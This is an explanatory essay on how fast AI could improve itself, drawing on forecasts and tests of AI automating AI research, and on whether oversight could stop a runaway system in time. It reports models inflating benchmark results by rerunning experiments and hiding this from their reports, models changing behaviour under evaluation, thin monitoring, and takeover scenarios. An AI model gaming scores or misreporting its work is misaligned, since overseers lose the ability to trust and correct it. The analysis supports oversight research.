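Chips are the most widely discussed limit on the speed of research. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a study mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, estimates that "effective compute", or computing power adjusted for how well algorithms use it, has grown about tenfold a year over the past decade. Each year, a dollar has bought about 1.5 times as much computing power as the year before, spending on hardware has grown about 2.5 times, and algorithms have needed about a third as much computing power to reach the same performance. Multiplying 1.5, 2.5 and 3 gives about 11, which Genewein and colleagues round down to 10.

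In the growth model, a steady tenfold yearly increase in effective compute means p = 1 and g of about 2.3, close to the 2 in the table. But ability may not grow at the same rate as effective compute. If ability rises by a fixed amount each time effective compute grows tenfold, today's trend gives only linear progress. If ability rises in proportion to effective compute, progress is exponential. Genewein and colleagues think either could be true, or something in between.

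Hardware would be the hardest part of effective compute for a bootstrap-capable system to increase, and its supply is already tight. In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin says that the world's available computing power is tripling every year, but that the number of machines that can print advanced chips is growing by only 20 per cent a year. Between December 2025 and July 2026, the price of renting an Nvidia H100, a chip from 2022, rose by half.

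AI companies need chips for experiments as well as for running AI researchers. In 2025 Greenblatt guessed that OpenAI was using about half its computing power for experiments, a quarter for large training runs and a quarter to serve customers. If AI could do all the research, he thought a company might use a fifth to run its AI workers, three-fifths for experiments and a fifth for training. Its experiments would then get only 20 per cent more computing power, even though almost none would be left to serve customers. Yet in the same discussion he imagined the company having the equivalent of 20,000 top researchers, each working 50 times as fast as a person.

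Suppose such a company could run 1,000 large experiments a month. Each of the 20,000 researchers could run one every 20 months, which would feel like more than 80 years to someone working 50 times as fast. Adding researchers would only lengthen the wait, so the AIs would have to get more out of each experiment by choosing better ones, learning from smaller ones or making the code more efficient. How well they could do this is one of the main disagreements between forecasts of takeoff speed. Byrnes's brain-like AI would largely avoid the wait, since he expects it to need so little computing power.

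Some experiments must also run in sequence, however many chips researchers have, because the result of one determines what to try next. A July 2026 report featured in Epoch AI's *The future of AI* concludes that limits on parallel work could delay a singularity even after AI has automated research. Genewein and colleagues likewise expect digital researchers to spend time waiting for larger and larger experiments, and they expect physical work, such as developing a new process for making chips, to slow the loop further.

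### Training time

A better algorithm does not improve the AI that discovered it until somebody uses it to change or replace that AI. For many improvements, this means training a new model, which can take months.

If a training round takes three months, a company can complete four in a year, and each new model would have to be about 5.6 times as capable as the last for capability to rise a thousandfold in that year. With monthly rounds, each model would have to be only about 1.8 times as capable as the last. Early on, a company might shorten its rounds by training smaller models, but these would usually be less capable.

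The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group led by *AI 2027* lead author Daniel Kokotajlo, left retraining time out of its model until August 2026. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) added a simulation of the leading company's training runs, which made the predicted rise in capability somewhat slower and a very fast rise less likely. They acknowledge that real research may include other slow steps they have not thought of.

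Some improvements avoid full retraining. A company can run more copies of a model, adjust its weights with a short further round of training, or improve its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and organises its work. An AI could rewrite its scaffold in seconds, but Ord doubts that this would make the AI much more capable, because a fixed model would soon run out of useful changes to make. Designing a successor to the machines that print today's chips could take decades. The fastest methods of improvement probably offer the least room for growth, and overall speed depends on how capable AI can become before it needs the slower ones.

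### Diminishing returns

Genewein and colleagues cite economists who estimate that keeping up Moore's law, the exponential improvement of computer chips, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the 1970s. If AI research follows the same pattern, an AI workforce would have to keep growing just to maintain the same pace of progress.

But it is much easier to add AI researchers than human ones. Genewein and colleagues calculate that if effective compute grows tenfold a year, a company could run 18 times as many AI researchers after a bit more than a year. They note that this slightly overstates the speed, because part of the tenfold growth comes from higher spending. Without that part, effective compute would grow 4.5-fold a year, and the same increase in researchers would take nearly two years. Even at that rate, an AI company could offset half a century of declining productivity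 within two years.

Genewein and colleagues conclude that research getting harder may be only a minor obstacle, but their calculation covers only the thinking and leaves out the experiments. If each new idea also takes a larger experiment to test, 18 times as many researchers will need many more chips.

They consider it more plausible that self-improvement would stall for lack of good feedback. To improve, an AI needs a way to tell whether a change has made its successor better. This is easy if the task is to make a program run faster, and much harder if it is to make better judgements about what to research. No one has a reliable test of general intelligence above the human level. An AI that optimised its successors against a flawed test might produce models that were better at the test and little else. Such models could still be dangerous, but their high scores would not mean they were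 close to overwhelming capability.

*From AGI to ASI* also discusses a more speculative limit. Present AI learns mostly from what people have written, so it might be unable to form fundamentally new concepts. A language model trained only on texts from before Newton would probably not have arrived at general relativity. If new concepts have to come from contact with the physical world, AI could advance no faster than laboratory science. The report lists recent mathematical results by AI, including a proof about the equations of fluid flow, which are some evidence against this idea. But mathematics doesn't require experiments, so these results are weak evidence about whether AI could make similar advances in physics or biology.

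### Greenblatt's forecast

In February 2025 Greenblatt's median guess was that once AI had fully automated the research at an AI company, progress would become about 20 times as fast and stay that way for a few months or years. He expected algorithms to improve enough in the first year to get the same performance from between a hundred-thousandth and a millionth of the computing power. At the threefold yearly improvement that Genewein and colleagues use, that gain would take 10 to 13 years.

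A twentyfold speed-up that lasted would cut the 3.5 years in the p = 1 example to about two months. In Greenblatt's slow case, progress would be barely faster than before, most likely because the AI researchers would all be waiting for the same chips, and the thousandfold rise would still take about 3.5 years. He thought there was a one in four chance that progress would be that slow or slower. Greenblatt stressed that the evidence was poor, because forecasters had to extrapolate to conditions very different from those they could observe.

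The forecast is nearly two years old and was made before AI sped up research much. Greenblatt's more recent estimates are of AI's current effect. According to the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Greenblatt expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* cites a private estimate by Greenblatt that AI had raised the productivity of AI research labour by a factor of 1.7. The two estimates are compatible, because researchers who get 1.7 times as much done with the same number of chips will not make progress 1.7 times as fast.

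In November 2026 METR, a research nonprofit that studies AI capabilities, reported that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. This suggests that Greenblatt's figure for 2026 was too low. His 20-fold figure is not necessarily too low, since AI may help a great deal with the easier parts of research before a shortage of chips limits further gains.

### Kokotajlo's forecast

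Kokotajlo and colleagues responded to the METR report within days. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive during 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. At roughly that point, a company would rather keep only its AI researchers than have only the world's best human researchers. The forecast's title places the intelligence explosion in the same year. An AI at this level could presumably continue without people, so it would be near the beginning of its bootstrapping time.

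Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, as saying that some evidence "naively implies" extreme superintelligence within a year. A naive extrapolation, however, assumes that none of the limits on chips, experiments or training time will take hold. Cotra expects AIs that had gone through the feedback loop to be able to develop new weapons very quickly and overpower human civilisation very easily. Mother Jones also reports that even most people who worry about AI takeover expect the most extreme risks to be a few years away rather than a few months.

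In a later post, *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi also disagrees with the date. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50 per cent and warns against treating full superintelligence that year as the baseline. He notes that small changes in how fast progress accelerates can greatly change when things happen. The same is true of the growth model. If p is 1.2 instead of 1.5, for example, the thousandfold rise takes about 22 months instead of less than 12.

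Slower progress could still lead to very capable AI. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) describes a model with eight parameters, compared with 33 in the AI Futures Project's model. METR's model doesn't assume that coding is fully automated or that AI has superhuman judgement about what to research, but in most of its simulations research output still rises between 300-fold and 3,000-fold by 2035. If a thousandfold rise in research ability were enough for takeover, this would put the danger about nine years away rather than one.

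### What people have measured and what they have guessed

The best-supported figures in these forecasts describe the past, because researchers can count chips, add up spending and compare how much computing power different algorithms need. Even these figures are uncertain. Genewein and colleagues use a threefold yearly gain from better algorithms but cite another estimate of sixfold, and they warn that errors in the separate factors multiply.

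METR's estimate of Anthropic's present speed-up is less certain because it rests partly on judgement. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. Anthropic also redacted the analysis in METR's report of what might hold progress back, thezvi reports. That analysis would do more than any other part of the report to show how long the speed-up could continue, so outsiders have very little evidence of how close Anthropic is to a bottleneck.

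Estimates of how long a takeoff would last depend mostly on judgements. In August Halstead adjusted the AI Futures Project's simulations of the period between AI that can fully automate coding and AI that matches the top human experts at virtually every kind of mental work. Halstead gave each simulation a maximum length, drawn at random from two years, five years, ten years and no limit, to allow for AI that helps to make better chips. Halstead also gave a quarter of the simulations a minimum length of six months, to allow for slow steps missing from the model. Lifland shortened the model's predictions for similar reasons. Neither of them derived these adjustments from data, though the adjustments may be sensible.

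Forecasters also use judgement to decide what a measurement means. METR measures the length of tasks, in human working time, that AI can complete at a given success rate. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo lowered his estimate of the task length needed for full automation of coding from three years to one, because a new model had impressed him. Along with new data and a faster estimated trend, this helped make his median date for that milestone more than a year earlier. Only three months before, the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) had put the milestone three to five years later than the group's previous model had.

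Ord also notes that an AI's task length could rise to infinity simply because it had become perfectly reliable at one kind of computer work. It might still learn slowly or lack creativity, and other systems might be far more capable. A sharp rise in task lengths therefore need not mean that general ability is exploding.

Better data would not remove all the uncertainty. Genewein and colleagues hope researchers will find scaling laws for self-improvement, which would let them predict from early results where the process will level off. Ord argues that nobody can confirm or rule out an explosion from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, because feedback may later weaken or strengthen. He would still count strong feedback as some evidence that an explosion is coming, especially if the feedback is getting stronger.

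He also suggests watching the generation time and thinks it may be wise to require leading AI companies to report it, particularly for the main stages of training. Companies could do this without agreeing on a definition of intelligence, because they already know when each training run began and ended. If a company's rounds shrank from six months to six weeks, regulators could see the change without knowing p.

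## How close present AI systems are to improving themselves

To build its successor without people, an AI would have to do all the work that researchers and engineers now do between one model and the next. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has listed more than sixty such tasks and rated, on a scale of 0 to 5, how far present AI automates each one. Present systems do much of the engineering well, sometimes better than people. They do worse when they aren't given an exact goal, and AI companies and outside testers disagree about how much this limits them.

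### Tasks with a fixed goal

Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released its coding agent Claude Code, the share was in the low single digits. Engineers now mostly describe what they want and review what Claude produces. Many of them think its code was worse than theirs in late 2025 and is now about as good.

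Anthropic also gives every new model the same optimisation task. The model receives code that trains a small AI and has to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing correctness checks. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic considered too good at hacking for general release, made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. Anthropic warns that the size of the gain depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, so the result does not imply that real training runs will become 52 times as fast. But every model started from the same code, so the rise from three to 52 shows rapid progress at this kind of work.

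OpenAI's agents have improved too, but unevenly. *Research acceleration*, a November 2026 update from OpenAI, estimates how often agents complete real research tasks at the company without help. The success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 35 per cent at launching them and 25 per cent at writing the software that runs finished models.

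A long project combines many such tasks, so it is more likely to fail than any one of them. If a project needed one task of each of these three kinds, and the chances of success were independent, an agent would finish it unaided about 7 per cent of the time. The agent could retry a failed task, but only if it noticed the failure. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that people have to correct.

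One of the closest examples so far of a model building another model also comes from OpenAI. The Decoder reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a model from mid-2026, post-trained a smaller model called Luna by itself from a fairly vague prompt. Post-training is the later stage of training, in which developers shape the skills and behaviour of a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, though Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, point out that the company's 81-page technical document on the model does not mention it. System B would also have to build something considerably more capable than itself, which is much harder than completing one stage of training for a smaller model.

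### Why more code does not mean equally faster research

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical engineer at Anthropic added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

Even if all the code were good, producing it eight times as fast would speed up research by much less. Suppose a researcher spends half the week coding and the other half choosing experiments and interpreting the results. If AI makes the coding eight times as fast and changes nothing else, a week's work takes 56 per cent of a week, so research becomes about 1.8 times as fast. If coding took no time, research would be only twice as fast. This is an example of Amdahl's law, a rule from computing that the slow parts of a process limit the gain from speeding up the rest.

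The same reasoning suggests that much of the new code is for work that people used to skip. A commenter discussing an analysis by Thomas Kwa of METR considered the case in which research always needs coding and other work in fixed proportions, and each originally took half the time. Faster coding could then at most double total code output. An eightfold rise means that engineers are also using code for other things. Anthropic's examples include exploratory tools and long-postponed clean-up. In April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one type of error a thousandfold. The fixes were useful, but the engineer in charge thought they would have taken a person four years, and nobody had considered them worth that much time.

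Employees' estimates of their productivity are not much better as evidence. In March 2026 Anthropic polled 130 people on its research teams, and their median estimate was that they produced about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. The company thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. By October, staff who used its best internal model were reporting a factor of about 12 on average, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. That is far above the twofold speed-up that METR estimates for the whole company. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR treated the staff polls as very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's speed-up does not carry over to a whole company.

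Human review of code has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, and employees now have far more ideas and tools than the company can pursue. Still, Anthropic argues that the volume of work matters more in AI than critics think. Ideas that change the field come years apart, and between them researchers mostly make a model larger, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Claude is good at this cycle. On this view, AI could speed up research a great deal even if people always had to choose the direction.

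### Research that needs judgement

Anthropic accepts that people are still better at what it calls research taste and judgement: choosing which problems matter, which results to trust and when to give up on an approach. Two of its experiments suggest that Claude is improving at some of these skills.

In one study, agents running on Claude tested whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap they closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and what the strong model achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 per cent of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment themselves, but people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result did not transfer cleanly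 to full-size models.

The second experiment used 129 moments from real research sessions in which an Anthropic researcher had taken an unhelpful direction. Various models saw the work up to that point and proposed a next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then judged whether the proposal was better than what the researcher did. Claude Opus 4.5, the company's best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of the comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026.

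However, the person had chosen poorly at all of these moments. Anthropic also tried 127 moments when the person's next step was already strong, and the models' suggestions won only about 20 per cent of the time. Researchers don't know in advance which of their decisions will go wrong, so they can't tell when following the model would help. The experiment is therefore better evidence that models are improving than that they already match human researchers.

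Outside researchers have set harder tests. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes one by Epoch AI in which models had to invent a new post-training method. The standard for comparison was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a recent method by human researchers in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. Neither GPT-5.6 Sol nor Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had seen the paper on that method. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time, no internet access and a strong existing method to beat.

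Neither model came close to matching the human method. On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35 per cent of the human method's gain, but its method made training much slower. After adjusting for this, Owen and Bye put the figure at 15 per cent, and even that gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods that the model could see. Fable 5's method did not improve performance.

Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both made their results look better than they were. When they stopped making progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored well by chance. Their working notes show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", then mentioned them only in passing in its report. GPT-5.6 Sol left its repeats out of its report altogether. An AI that tried to improve itself this way would keep changes that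 did nothing. People can check for this now, but in a project without people, the AI would have to catch it.

Models struggled to reproduce the human paper's method even when they knew it. Two newer models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the method, while Fable 5.1 gave up on rebuilding it after several failed experiments. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the paper, but the model still fell short. Models therefore have trouble both thinking of unfamiliar ideas and carrying them out.

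The test covers only one invention, and a published method is a demanding standard because researchers rarely publish the many methods that fail. Owen and Bye add that recent models do far better than models would have a year earlier. In tests by the AI company Prime Intellect, also without internet access, no run produced a fundamentally new method either. But some models chose, carried out and interpreted experiments much better than others, which suggests that these skills can improve.

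Kirgis and colleagues tested an AI agent on whole research projects instead of one invention. They obtained the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt and how far people can control them. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that analyzes tables no longer resemble the kind of data it was built to handle. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and further credits for experiments. The papers' authors, who had spent months on the questions, then reviewed the results as they would a conference paper.

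They rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done the engineering well, reviewing the literature, repairing faulty computing environments and running hundreds of experiments without help. Their first hypotheses were sensible and resembled the human authors' early ideas. But the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within ten hours, after trying them on small sets of artificial or hand-picked data. One agent failed to build the detector and then argued that no such detector could exist, which its reviewer called a huge leap.

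The agents could ask another AI for reviews, and these reviews found many of the faults that the human experts later found. But the agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have started again. Each agent finished with more than half of its $3,000 unspent. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol, using OpenAI's own software for agents, and saw nearly all the same failures. This time the agent overspent early and ran out of money with almost 100 hours left.

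Unlike the models in Epoch AI's test, these agents did not misrepresent their results, and they dropped attractive claims when the evidence went against them. One possible reason is that Epoch AI asked its models to raise a number, whereas Kirgis and colleagues asked for a paper.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the submissions. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of them are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. They asked 12 collaborators for predictions beforehand. Nearly all who answered expected the agents to get stuck in engineering errors, so even people who work on AI had underestimated the agents' engineering ability. The median estimate of the chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance was 30 per cent.

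The tests may also understate what the leading companies can do. Kirgis and colleagues could not test Fable 5 properly because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do advanced AI research. The same limits may have lowered the model's score in Epoch AI's test. Anthropic also has stronger models that outsiders cannot use.

Much of the remaining disagreement is about how often AI development needs open-ended research. Anthropic uses "open-ended" partly for problems with a clear test of success, such as finding out why an upgrade is crashing thousands of training jobs. Claude's success rate on its hardest tasks of this kind reached 76 per cent in May 2026, as judged by another copy of Claude. The two NeurIPS questions had no such test. If most progress comes from solving problems that do, AI could do a large part of the work now. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much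 progress comes from such problems.

### A company that moves twice as fast

Tests of agents working alone don't measure how much AI helps when people supply the judgement. The best evidence on this is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which is the source of the twofold speed-up figure. METR spent 11 weeks, from August to October, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 of its staff.

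Its main measure was an index that combines a model's scores on many tests. Since October 2025, scores for Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training doesn't explain the change. But Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the figure ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

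The index may also exaggerate the improvement because it relies on tasks that are easy to check, which are the tasks AI is best at. Infobae adds that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make a return to normal look like an acceleration. But the figure could soon be too low if Anthropic automates more of its research. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next 12 months, but it had changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times and was not confident in this finding.

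Outsiders can't check most of this, because Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, who accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to verify but thinks publishing the material would have given rivals a roadmap.

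Staff told METR that AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although METR saw some signs that fully autonomous contributions will soon matter more. According to McCandlish, METR concluded that AI cannot yet, on its own, make the most important contributions to training a model. If so, Anthropic's AI is closer to System C than to System B, since System C speeds up researchers but achieves little without them. A twofold speed-up could come from either system, because it measures what people and AI achieve together.

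AI help with research does affect how long the present situation will last. If AI helps people finish the next model in half the time, that model's abilities arrive sooner, including any ability to work alone. Anthropic had planned for this by setting a threshold at the point where AI speeds up its research enough to make two years of progress in one. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that by then the company intended to have made its models harder to steal and to be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. In August, Anthropic said it did not believe its models had reached the threshold. According to thezvi, Cotra personally thinks they now have.

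### Why limited capability reassures less over time

In October 2026 METR also reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was correct, mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. It thought the company's report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and was not confident that such an assessment would have detected a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

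Limited capability is good reason for reassurance when only people can increase it, because they could examine the system again before doing so. A bootstrap-capable system could remove the limit itself, so a finding that it was not capable enough to take over might no longer be true by the next review. System B, for example, would need only three months to remove the limit.

METR published its review of the misalignment claim on 20 October, 97 days after 15 July, the date Anthropic's risk report applied to. System B would have finished its project about a week earlier. By October, according to The Indian Express, Anthropic had also completed training runs for two more internal models since July. People directed that work, and there is no sign that a model was secretly building a successor. But a review that takes this long could not protect anyone from a system able to build one.

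Once limited capability no longer protects people, their safety depends on whether the AI system has good aims and whether anyone would notice if it did not. METR found Anthropic's evidence weakest in these two areas. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it focused on capability because it considered capability limits more important than alignment in reducing the risk of losing control of current models. It expected alignment to matter more as capability grew. METR did not believe Sol could fully automate AI research, but it warned that its measurements of the length of task Sol could complete were not robust.

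It is also hard to tell when the change has happened. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. METR and Anthropic disagreed about a threshold that is meant to come well before full automation, and METR reached its view nearly four months after that date. They could disagree in the same way about whether a system had become bootstrap-capable.

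The results from Epoch AI and from Kirgis and colleagues support the view that AI systems are still limited in the capability that matters most here, sustained research. An agent that gives up on its best ideas within ten hours would probably not get far with a three-month secret project to build an AI system better than itself.

### What researchers expect

AI researchers' opinions are weaker evidence than these tests, but they cover questions the tests can't answer, such as what happens after AI can do research alone. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews held with 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies and four had previously. Nine were academics, and the rest came from other companies and non-profits. The interviewers asked how AI would speed up AI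 research, whether an intelligence explosion would follow, which milestones would give warning, whether companies would keep their best systems to themselves, and how the risks compared with others from AI.

Twenty of the 25 researchers interviewed named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The most common reason was that it would speed up all the other risks, and 17 worried that people and institutions would not keep up. Only two clearly rejected the idea that AI could recursively improve itself, but 16 raised technical doubts about explosive growth, most often about computing power.

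People at the leading companies tended to see a clear path to automated research, while academics more often saw obstacles that would need new ideas. Those at the companies had watched capabilities rise quickly and had seen earlier objections turn out to be wrong. But people who believe in rapid progress are more likely to join such companies, and the companies have a reason to impress investors. Academics described the opposite pressure, since colleagues might mock them for raising the subject.

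We can't infer from this sample what AI researchers in general believe. Only 25 of the 182 people Field and colleagues invited took part, and some of those invited were found by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement. One participant doubted that most AI researchers think about the problem at all. Field and colleagues also used Claude to classify some of the answers, and their counts don't always agree. In their summary, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to keep advanced research systems increasingly for internal use, but in their detailed results it was half of the 20 who answered clearly.

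More than a year later, some of the participants' expectations can be checked. Fifteen had distinguished between having research ideas and carrying them out, and many of them expected AI to have more trouble with the ideas. Two others thought the difficulty would be telling good ideas from bad ones. The results from Kirgis and colleagues fit both accounts. The agents they tested started with reasonable ideas but judged them badly and could not find better ones. One doctoral student had suggested a milestone in which an AI proposes a new approach to post-training and confirms that it works on a large model. The student expected milestones of this kind within one or two years. In Epoch AI's test, models tried something similar on a smaller scale and failed, with about a year of that period left.

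Anthropic, which wants the world to have the option of pausing AI development, thinks that in the next stage AI will most likely do a large share of that work while people still set the direction. It considers a stall unlikely because every capability it can measure has so far kept improving. It does not claim that full self-improvement is inevitable.

Jack Clark forecasts a more than 60 per cent chance that a model will fully train its successor by the end of 2028. In support, *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026) cites METR's measure of the length of tasks that AI systems can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. This length rose from about 30 seconds in 2022 to 40 minutes in 2024 and about 12 hours in early 2026. Anthropic says it now doubles roughly every four months. If that rate continued, eight more doublings by the end of 2028 would bring it to about 3,000 hours, or a year and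 a half of full-time work.

The trend is real, but the 60 per cent figure is a personal estimate by someone whose company is trying to automate its research. An AI might succeed half the time at longer and longer well-defined tasks and still fail at the kind of judgement that Kirgis and colleagues tested. Others expect the milestone sooner. According to thezvi, the writer Benjamin Todd extrapolated from Anthropic's internal data that Claude would be leading the company's research by mid-2027 and could plausibly be close to full automation by the end of that year.

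A model that trained its successor without human help might still not be bootstrap-capable, because the gains could level off below what a takeover requires. But the research would no longer need people, and their control would depend on whether they could still withhold chips or stop the training.

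## Whether a capability limit could take effect in time

Withholding chips or stopping a training run takes time, and so does deciding to do it. The case for holding AI at approved capability levels assumes that people can act before a system that exceeds its level becomes overwhelmingly capable. They have to detect the rise, decide what to do about it and carry out the decision, so a limit works only if

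detection time + decision time + stopping time < bootstrapping time that remains.

A government with full legal power to halt a training run may still fail to stop it if its order takes effect after training has finished.

### A response that takes three and a half months

Suppose a developer needs a month to confirm that an AI's capability is rising dangerously, regulators need two months to agree to stop the work, and shutting it down takes another two weeks. The earlier growth model gives the latest time this response could start and still finish in time. The model is dA/dt = gA^p, where A is the AI's research ability and p is the strength of the feedback. As before, g is 2 per year, and takeover becomes possible when ability has risen a thousandfold.

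| Strength of feedback | Time to a thousandfold rise | Latest start for a 3.5-month response | Latest start for a one-month response |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | about 31 years | about 980-fold | about 995-fold |
| p = 1 | 3.5 years | about 560-fold | about 850-fold |
| p = 1.5 | 11.6 months | about tenfold | about 76-fold |

At p = 1, ability grows by a factor of 1.8 in the three and a half months the response takes, so the response can wait until A is 1,000/1.8, or about 560. At p = 1.5, the time left before the danger point is 1/√A − 1/√1,000 years. Setting this equal to three and a half months, or 0.29 years, gives an A of about 9.6. The response must begin when ability has risen only about tenfold, because ability will rise another hundredfold before the response is complete.

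Nobody would know p in advance, and early progress would reveal too little about it. If p = 1, the tenfold rise comes after about 14 months, two years before a response is needed, so approvers who want protection against the faster case have to accept that they may act two years early.

System B in the earlier example needs three months to bootstrap itself. If a response began only after that process had started and took three and a half months, it would come too late to stop the system, so a capability limit would have to be in force already.

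*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses historical data to estimate how fast the rise might be. Its co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They calculate that once AI does all AI research, progress could become ten times as fast within about 17 months. In the growth model, their figures correspond to a p of about 1.4 and a g of about 1.6. Ability would then rise a thousandfold in about 18 months, and the same response would have to begin when ability had risen about 34-fold. The calculation ignores shortages of chips and data, and the evidence for it is thin. In two of the three research areas it draws on, the 90 per cent range includes values at which progress would slow down.

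### Why people may notice late

Companies test their models at intervals. If a developer tested every three months and p were 1.5, it would measure A at 1.8, then 4, then 16. Only 2.6 months would remain after the third test, so the developer would have to act on the second test's result, when the AI was only four times as capable as at the start.

Testing more often can make the tests worse. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) records that the company lengthened the interval between evaluations from three months to six in 2024 to avoid rushed work. The current version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires a risk report every three to six months. It also requires a separate analysis to be published within 30 days if the company determines that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. This is a sensible fix, but the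 30 days begin only once the company has made that determination.

A test also measures what an AI does, which may be less than what it can do, so a high score is better evidence that an AI has a capability than a low score is that it lacks it. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) warns that models increasingly recognise when people are evaluating them and change their behaviour. It adds that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had trained to be misaligned.

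Companies use their best models internally before releasing them, sometimes for months, so outsiders who follow only public models may miss a change in the pace of progress. According to thezvi, Anthropic's internal models ruled out the view that there had been a single jump and no lasting acceleration, but someone looking only at its public models could still argue for it. Chan and colleagues find that existing reporting laws either do not adequately cover AI used for a company's own research or do not specify what the company must report.

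People inside the companies see only a little of what AI agents do. Pistillo and colleagues report that Anthropic's automated monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, roughly one or two in every thousand, and that people review about 50 of them, or at most one in a million of all transcripts. Olson (2026), in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"*, writes that OpenAI and Anthropic are also investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models took steps that outside evaluators would consider problematic. A serious warning could remain in that backlog for weeks.

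People still approve the most consequential steps, such as an expensive training run. Pistillo and colleagues expect companies to begin delegating these decisions too, because each remaining human decision slows down an otherwise automated process. A misaligned agent could then approve a training run that a limit was meant to prevent.

### A model of the race between AI and oversight

EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, has built a mathematical model that helps test whether warnings would come early enough. It divides the AI labour used to build new AI into two pools. Cooperative work helps people oversee and correct the next generation, while uncooperative work makes the next generation harder to oversee and more likely to be uncooperative too. Cooperative AI also produces some uncooperative AI by accident, an effect EleutherAI calls leakage.

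Developers can correct only the misbehaviour they know about. The share of it that they observe is

O = m/(m + e),

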